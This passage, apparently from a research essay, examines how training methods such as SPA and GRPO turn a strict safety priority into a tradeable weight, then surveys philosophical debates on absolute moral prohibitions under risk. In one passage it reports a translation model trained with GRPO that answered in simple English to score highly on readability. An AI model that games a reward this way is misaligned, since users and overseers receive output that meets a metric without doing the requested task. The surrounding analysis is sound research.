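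Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, apply a lexicographic order to training data. The model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them itself. In each training pair, the preferred response is the safer one, or the more helpful one if the two tie on safety. Huang and colleagues argue that a developer can't follow the textbook lexicographic method, which would require fully optimising a language model for safety before starting on helpfulness.

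The pairs follow a strict order, but the training formula weakens it by giving each pair a weight that increases with the difference between the two responses' total scores. Suppose the preferred response scores 9 for safety and 4 for helpfulness, and the other scores 6 and 7. Both total 13, so the pair has a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it. Pairs in which one response is better on both aims get large weights. The formula therefore gives the least influence to pairs where safety and helpfulness conflict most evenly, the pairs where the priority matters.

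The results show a compromise too. On one set of safety prompts with a Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning on example answers scored 9.79 for safety and 3.20 for helpfulness, while SPA scored 8.85 and 6.22. Many users would prefer SPA's balance, but a strict priority on safety would favour ordinary fine-tuning. On another set, SPA did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both, scoring 9.90 for safety and 7.14 for helpfulness.

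### Losing the priority through normalisation

Even a carefully weighted reward can lose its proportions before it reaches the model. Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each response's reward $r_j$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

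The advantage $A_j$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of response $j$. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps advantages similar in size across prompts, but also erases information.

Liu and colleagues show this with groups of two responses, where each response gets two rewards of 0 or 1. The table applies their calculation to helpfulness and safety, in that order, and adds a case where safety has a weight of 5. Separate normalisation means calculating an advantage for each reward and then adding the advantages.

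| Rewards of the two responses | Safety weight | Advantages after normalising the sum | Advantages after normalising separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 5 | −0.71, 0.71 | −2.83, 2.83 |

When GRPO normalises the sum, a response that is better on both aims gets no more credit than one that is better only on safety. Normalising also removes the effect of the safety weight's size in the last row, where any weight above 1, whether 1.1 or 1,000, gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. In larger groups the weight has some effect, but the overall size of the advantages stays the same.

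This has one benefit for a strict priority. If all the responses in a group are equally safe, the safety reward cancels out and GRPO scales the differences in helpfulness back to full size, however large the weight on safety. Helpfulness then decides only between responses that tie on safety, much as in a lexicographic order. But learned safety scores rarely tie exactly. If safety has a weight of 100, random errors of 0.01 in the safety scores count as much as the whole difference between a useless response and a perfect one.

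*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) identifies a related problem. When GRPO normalises a sum of rewards, the reward that varies most has the most influence. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. A safety reward that is nearly always 1 varies little, so it may have little influence.

In one experiment, a Llama model was trained to translate English into accurate, readable Japanese. The readability score varied more than the accuracy score. In one example, the model trained with GRPO answered in simple English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. Across the whole test set, a language-model judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 per cent of the time. Normalising each reward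 separately raised this to 68.8 per cent.

Liu and colleagues recommend the same separate normalisation, followed by a further adjustment across the whole training batch. They compared this method with GRPO by training small models to use software tools. Over five runs with the smaller model, average accuracy rose from 30.2 per cent with GRPO to 32.8 per cent with their method, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps more of the differences between rewards, but the model they trained this way never learned the required format.

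Separate normalisation gives every reward equal influence by default, which is wrong if safety should come first. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive constant beforehand leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. A developer who tries to prioritise safety by multiplying its score by 10 therefore achieves nothing, because normalisation divides by 10 again. The weight has to come after normalisation, as in Liu and colleagues' formula:

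$$A = w_h A_h + w_s A_s$$

Even then, the weight doesn't have its usual meaning. If one response in a group of 16 scores 0 for safety and the rest score 1, its safety advantage is −3.75. If half the group scores 0, each of those responses gets about −0.97. The penalty for the same violation depends on how often the model's other responses to that prompt are unsafe. Stronger penalties for rare violations may be useful, but they apply only when a violation appears in the group. If one response in 10,000 is unsafe, about one group in 625 contains a violation.

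Developers can also treat the two rewards differently. *AlphaAlign* (2025) combines a safety reward for correctly refusing malicious requests with a helpfulness reward that it normalises within the group. Refusing a harmless request earns no helpfulness reward, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

### Written priorities and trained ones

A developer can state a strict priority in a policy and still train on a reward that allows trade-offs. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to make the model as helpful as possible "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". But their reward is higher for a response with a safety score of 0.8 and a helpfulness score of 1.0 than for a fully compliant one with a helpfulness score of 0.7.

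OpenAI trains the model on its written policy in two stages. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit activity, and each category has written rules. In the first stage, the developers add these rules to the prompt and record how a model reasons about them and answers. They then train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the rules. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards responses for helpfulness and for following the rules.

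In the first stage, a strict rule can stay strict because every example answer can follow it. One such rule, in OpenAI's policy, requires the model to refuse if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. In the second stage, compliance becomes a score between 0 and 1, and a borderline violation can earn a higher reward if it makes the answer much more helpful.

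Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, also starts from written principles. A language model judges responses against them, and those judgements help train the reward. Nayebi objects that this merges all the principles into one learned score, with no guarantee that the more important ones will prevail in a conflict. We therefore can't tell from the order of principles in a document which ones take priority in the trained reward.

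A reward could rank every safe response above every unsafe one without giving safety strict priority, because training maximises the average score. Suppose detailed answers score 1.0 when they stay within the policy and 0 when they break it, while cautious answers always score 0.6. If the model can't predict which detailed answers will break the policy, it gets a higher average score by giving detailed answers as long as fewer than 40 per cent of them break it.

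Tests of the trained model are therefore better evidence of its priorities than the policy or the reward formula. Yuan and colleagues asked people to judge responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated about 90 per cent of GPT-5's responses as safe, compared with 85 per cent for o3. They didn't see OpenAI's policy, so some of the responses they didn't rate as safe may have complied with it. To follow a strict rule against content that outside reviewers consider unsafe, a model would have needed a rate of 100 per cent.

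## Whether a moral priority should be absolute

Reducing several rewards to one number usually turns a strict moral priority into a large weight that enough of the other rewards can outweigh. That is a loss only if the priority should be strict, and moral philosophers disagree about whether any should be. Much of the recent debate concerns risk, because a rule that seems obviously right when the consequences of an act are certain can give strange results when they aren't.

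### Lexical priority and absolute prohibitions

John Rawls coined the term "lexical priority" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to settle conflicts between principles of justice. His first principle gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as the vote and freedom of conscience, and his second limits social and economic inequality. Because the first has lexical priority, a government may not take away basic liberties for any gain in wealth. Rawls saw that such an order works only if the higher principle makes limited demands that a society can meet. If the top principle required maximising happiness, a society could never finish satisfying it, and the lower principles would never apply. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári capped their donkey's food for much the same reason.

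Philosophers now use the term more widely. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, calls one moral requirement lexically prior to another if breaking it once is worse than breaking the other any number of times. His main example compares taking an innocent life with giving people mild, short headaches. Many people think no number of headaches could be worse than the death. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, collects similar claims about other goods, such as Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music.

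An absolute prohibition forbids a kind of act whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish people for crimes they didn't commit. This differs from giving top priority to minimising wrongful punishments. Suppose a judge could prevent two wrongful convictions in other courts by knowingly convicting one innocent person. Anscombe's prohibition forbids her to do so, even though minimising wrongful convictions would require it.

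If an ethical reward penalises every violation equally, the ethical-optimal policy minimises the number of violations. Discounting aside, it commits one violation today if that would keep the robot from committing two tomorrow. Lee-Stronach argues in *Morality, Uncertainty* that the debate about risk has often failed to distinguish between different types of theory that forbid acts regardless of the good they could do.

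### The case against a price

Under any finite exchange rate, enough minor harms outweigh a grave one. If a death is exactly as bad as a million headaches, then killing one person to spare 1,000,001 people a headache is an improvement, and a higher rate only raises the number of headaches required. Yet none of those people faces anything nearly as bad as death. Rawls objected to utilitarianism on similar grounds, saying that it adds up gains and losses across separate people as if they all belonged to one person. Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, and can be replaced by something equivalent, from persons, who have dignity and no equivalent.

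Defenders of absolute prohibitions add that a right isn't worth much if it gives way whenever the benefits are large enough. An agent that makes such exceptions is also easier to manipulate, because anyone who wants it to break the rule only has to convince it that enough is at stake. An absolute ban prevents this kind of manipulation, but it also rules out exceptions in real emergencies. Anscombe's ban, for example, would hold even if convicting one innocent person were the only way to stop a war.

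Many people find that consequence unacceptable. If the argument from risk is right, strict priorities also fail in ordinary life.

### The argument from risk

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, and later Huemer made this argument prominent. In outline, it has three premises:

1. Almost every act carries some chance of violating the prohibition.
2. Under a strict priority, any extra chance of a violation outweighs any amount of lower goods.
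3. Lower goods should sometimes decide what we do.

If the first two premises are true, lower goods can matter only in choices between acts with exactly the same chance of a violation. Such ties are rare, so lower goods would almost never matter, which contradicts the third premise. On this argument, no priority of this kind is strict.

Huemer supports the first premise with the example of forgotten promises. Anyone may have made a promise years ago and forgotten it, so any act might break one. If a ban on breaking promises covers every act that has any chance of breaking one, then every act is wrong.

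A moral theory that guides action has to deal with chances, so an absolutist can't avoid the second premise just by saying that the prohibition concerns only what an act turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes an example from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should clearly prescribe A, even though either B or C would have the best result.

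The simplest way to apply a strict priority to risks is to treat a death as infinitely bad, but infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Martin Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three medicines for a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20 per cent for the first, 1 per cent for the second and one in 100 million for the third. If death is infinitely bad, all three are equally bad, and the doctor may choose any of them.

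A lexicographic order avoids this result. It compares the probabilities of death first, as in Hausner's theorem, and selects the safest medicine. But the second premise still holds. Suppose a short drive to the pharmacy has a one in 10 million chance of killing somebody. The lexicographic order ranks the drive below leaving any number of friends with headaches.

The main support for the third premise is that most people accept such drives. An absolutist could reply that lower goods still matter as means, since people without headaches may drive more safely. But then relieving a headache would matter only for its effect on the death rate, and the same reasoning keeps a robot in its parking bay.

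### Limiting the ban to intended harm

Some absolutists reject the first premise by appealing to the doctrine of double effect. In its absolute form, the doctrine is that harming innocent people intentionally is always wrong, while causing harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible. Drivers don't intend to hit anybody, so the ban doesn't apply to driving.

Huemer replies that people can be sure they intend to harm someone but unsure whether that person is innocent, as a criminal court is whenever it convicts. The absolutist could narrow the ban further, to acts whose aim includes harming someone innocent. But then a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender could say that he would have been just as satisfied if all the residents had been soldiers. Defenders of the doctrine want to condemn him, so they can't accept the narrower ban.

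The doctrine would also do little to protect people from machines like the hospital robot. The robot's collisions are all side effects of making deliveries, so a ban on intended harm would permit them whenever the deliveries were valuable enough.

### A threshold of probability

A more natural fix is to limit the second premise so that the prohibition applies only when the chance of a violation exceeds some threshold. Below that threshold, the agent may weigh the chance against other goods. The threshold can't be 100 per cent, because almost nothing is that certain and the prohibition would never apply.

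Jackson and Smith focus on a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows for certain whether the skier is doing it on purpose. On the view they criticise, killing the skier is absolutely wrong if the threat is unintentional.

Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent and there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group. Each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent, so the rule permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

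$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784$$

or 7.84 per cent, so the rule forbids shooting both. The verdict depends on whether we count two acts or one.

Huemer notes that many absolutists would allow killing the skier even if the threat were unintentional. He therefore prefers the example of criminal trials, since few people dispute the ban on punishing the innocent. With the same numbers, a court could convict either of two defendants but not both. This violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if each of two acts is acceptable whether or not you do the other, then doing both is acceptable. The phrase "whether or not" excludes cases such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one defuses it but cutting both sets it off.

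Strict duties to promote a good create the reverse problem. In another of his examples, a donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to keep working. For a follower of Parfit, a masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief if the chance of producing it is above a threshold. Each artist's chance would be slightly below the threshold, so if the gifts are judged separately, the money should go to the poor. But when the gifts are judged together, the chance of a masterpiece exceeds the threshold, so the donor should support both artists.

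The tolerance in a lexicographic learning algorithm has the same weakness, because small losses at each step add up.

Which risks a rule ignores as too improbable also depends on how we divide outcomes. Martin Smith imagines a friend taking one pill from a pile of 10 million, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, and a rule that ignores outcomes with a probability below one in 5 million. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million and the rule counts it. If taking each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million and the rule ignores all ten.

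Merging outcomes that are equally bad doesn't solve the problem. If the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people and so on, the outcomes would differ in value and the rule would ignore them again, even though more lives were at stake. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible doesn't help either, because each painkiller then also has a probability of one in 10 million, so the rule ignores every possible outcome and leaves nothing to compare.

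### Defending the threshold

Patrick Hawley (2008) answered Jackson and Smith by applying the threshold to sequences of acts as well as to single ones. As Huemer understands the reply, shooting the second skier is permissible only for someone who hasn't shot the first. On this view, we can't judge the two acts independently. The approach resembles giving a robot an allowance for a whole episode and keeping a running total.

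Huemer objects that a whole justice system would soon use up its allowance. Suppose the threshold is a 5 per cent chance of innocence, and courts convict only when the chance is a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. About 1,026 such convictions would still take the combined risk above 5 per cent. If each jury has its own allowance instead, a new jury can convict when it is 95 per cent sure of guilt, but one that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence has to be 99 per cent sure. A designer faces the same choice between an allowance for each robot and one for the whole hospital.

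Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) proposed a threshold for each person instead. An agent may not expose any one individual to more than a certain risk of having their rights violated. This permits shooting both skiers, because each shot puts a different person at risk. Huemer tests the proposal with a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, all of which would save many more lives than they cost. The threshold is 10 per cent:

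| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all non-combatants or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The rule forbids only the first tactic. If the soldier had to choose between the brother and a city, he would have to destroy the city. Limiting the risk to each individual controls how an agent distributes harm but doesn't limit the total.

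Martin Smith keeps the idea of a negligible risk but measures it differently. He would ignore an outcome only if it is abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a working car would need one, but picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile would not, even if the pile contained only one, so the agent has to take that risk seriously. This measure, which he calls normic risk, doesn't shrink when we divide an outcome into narrower ones. If someone has an 80 per cent chance of infection during an hour in a quarantine ward, the chance in any one second is tiny, but infection in that second would be no more surprising than infection in any other.

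Smith's version rejects the second premise only for abnormal outcomes, so it can keep a strict priority elsewhere. But it lets people ignore some large risks. By his rules, an event that could happen in several ways is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. So a fatal crash somewhere in 100 million short drives would be only as abnormal as a fatal crash on a single drive. If each drive has a one in 10 million risk of a fatal crash, the chance of at least one across all the drives is about 99.995 per cent. A company that runs a large fleet could therefore ignore deaths that are almost certain to happen.

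### Capping the lower good

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism using ordinary expected utility theory. On Martin Smith's description, each further headache adds less badness than the one before, and the total never passes a finite limit. A death can then be worse than any number of headaches without being infinitely bad. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn also find such a limit more promising than infinite importance, which they consider untenable under risk.

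An invented formula shows how this works. Let one death count as 1 and let $n$ headaches count as

$$h(n) = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \cdot \frac{n}{n+4}$$

Sparing one person a headache then justifies a risk of death of up to one in 5 million, so the drive to the pharmacy is acceptable. Sparing four people justifies a risk of up to one in 2 million. No number of headaches justifies a risk above one in a million, let alone a certain death. The priority therefore holds completely in choices without risk. The second premise is false because a very small risk of death can be worth taking.

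The drawback is that the importance of one person's headache now depends on how many others have one. If two strangers already have headaches, a third adds only about 0.95 in 10 million, and the drive for your friend is no longer worth the risk. A higher cap would delay this effect but let enough headaches justify a greater risk of death.

Smith objects that the approach places different values on different people's wellbeing. Barrington (2022) gives a related proof in *Deontological decision theory*. It shows that, given modest further assumptions, the view that an important good outweighs any amount of a trivial one conflicts with Separability, the principle that we may ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect.

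### Prohibitions that yield

Threshold deontology, a more moderate view, holds that a prohibition is overridden when enough harm is at stake. Its threshold is an amount of harm, not a probability. In a footnote, even Robert Nozick, whom Huemer counts among the absolutists, comes close to allowing such exceptions.

On one moderate view, killing a person counts as heavily as the loss of, say, 1,000 lives, so it is wrong to kill one person to save 900 but right to kill one to save 1,100. This is a weighted sum, and it handles risk easily, because a 4 per cent chance of killing someone counts as $0.04 \times 1{,}000 = 40$ lives. Two such acts count as 80 lives, whether we judge them together or separately. Huemer recommends finite weights for this reason, and says it is unclear what evidence favours absolutism over the moderate position. Absolutists would answer that they object to setting any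 such exchange rate between killing and lives saved.

A different version keeps the ban on killing strict when fewer than 1,000 lives would be saved, and otherwise counts only the total number of deaths. Oddly, this makes it wrong to kill one person to save 999 but right to kill 999 to save 1,000. The choice of 1,000 also looks arbitrary. The weighted version has an arbitrary number too, but it matters less there because the options are nearly equal in value when the number of lives is close to the line. The argument from risk also applies to the strict version, since a drive to the pharmacy saves far fewer than 1,000 lives and any chance of killing someone would still rule it out.

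### Steeply rising penalties for losses

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert propose another compromise in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. They pass each objective's value through a curve that gives diminishing credit for gains and penalties that grow exponentially with losses, then add the results. They wanted an agent that puts avoiding moral losses ahead of moral gains but can still act when every option involves a trade-off. They report that such an agent solved a toy problem called BreakableBottles faster than one that first had to reach a threshold on its safety objective.

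A simple curve with this shape is

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$$

A gain, however large, can never add more than 1. A moral loss of 0.5 subtracts 0.65, so a task gain of about 1.05 makes up for it. A moral loss of 1 subtracts 1.72, which no task gain can offset. The curve therefore allows trade-offs for small harms and acts like an absolute ban on larger ones. When the harm is uncertain, a large enough gain can offset even a moral loss of 3 if the probability of that loss is below about 5.2 per cent.

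However, the curve penalizes task losses in the same way. A task loss of 3 subtracts 19.1, while a moral loss of 2 subtracts only 6.4, so the agent would accept the moral loss to avoid the task loss. To give morality priority, the designer would have to use a gentler curve for the task or set the scales of the objectives carefully. Smith and colleagues list this calibration among their unsolved problems.

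They also warn that an agent with many objectives might never act. With the curve above, an act that loses 0.1 on each of ten moral objectives subtracts 1.05 in total, more than any task gain can add. They suggest that such paralysis could be a useful signal to ask a person.

The grouping of acts matters here too. Ten moral losses of 0.1 subtract 1.05 if the agent applies the curve at each step, but 1.72 if it applies the curve to their total.

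### What one continuous number can represent

A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues pointed out that their agent still maximises a single, more complicated objective. The other positions differ on this point:

| Position | Can one continuous number represent it? |
|---|---|
| Finite weight on each violation | Yes, as a weighted sum |
| Cap on the total value of lower goods | Yes, as the expected value of a non-linear utility |
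| Steeply rising penalties for losses | Yes, as a sum of curved functions |
| Ban above a threshold of probability | No, because the verdict jumps at the threshold |
| Ban that is strict until enough harm is at stake | No, because it is lexicographic below that point |
| Strict lexical priority | No |

Suppose a risky act has large benefits. Under the probability threshold, it ranks above every safe but less useful act when its risk is just below the threshold, and below all of them when its risk is just above. At the threshold, a continuous score would have to be at least as high as that of the best safe act in this group and no higher than that of the worst, which is impossible if those acts have different scores. A score with a jump can represent the rule if all forbidden acts count as equally bad.

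The agent also has to keep a running total if a cap or curve applies to totals, as it does with a limit on each episode.

A steep continuous score can imitate a jump, as Singh and colleagues' gate does around the allowed number of kills, though it will misjudge some acts very close to the threshold. A continuous score also has to let large benefits outweigh some very small chances of harm, but absolutists who accept the drive to the pharmacy already allow that. They have a stronger objection to a plain weighted sum, because enough headaches can outweigh a certain death. Capping the total value of the lower good meets that objection, but it makes one person's headache matter less when other people have headaches too.
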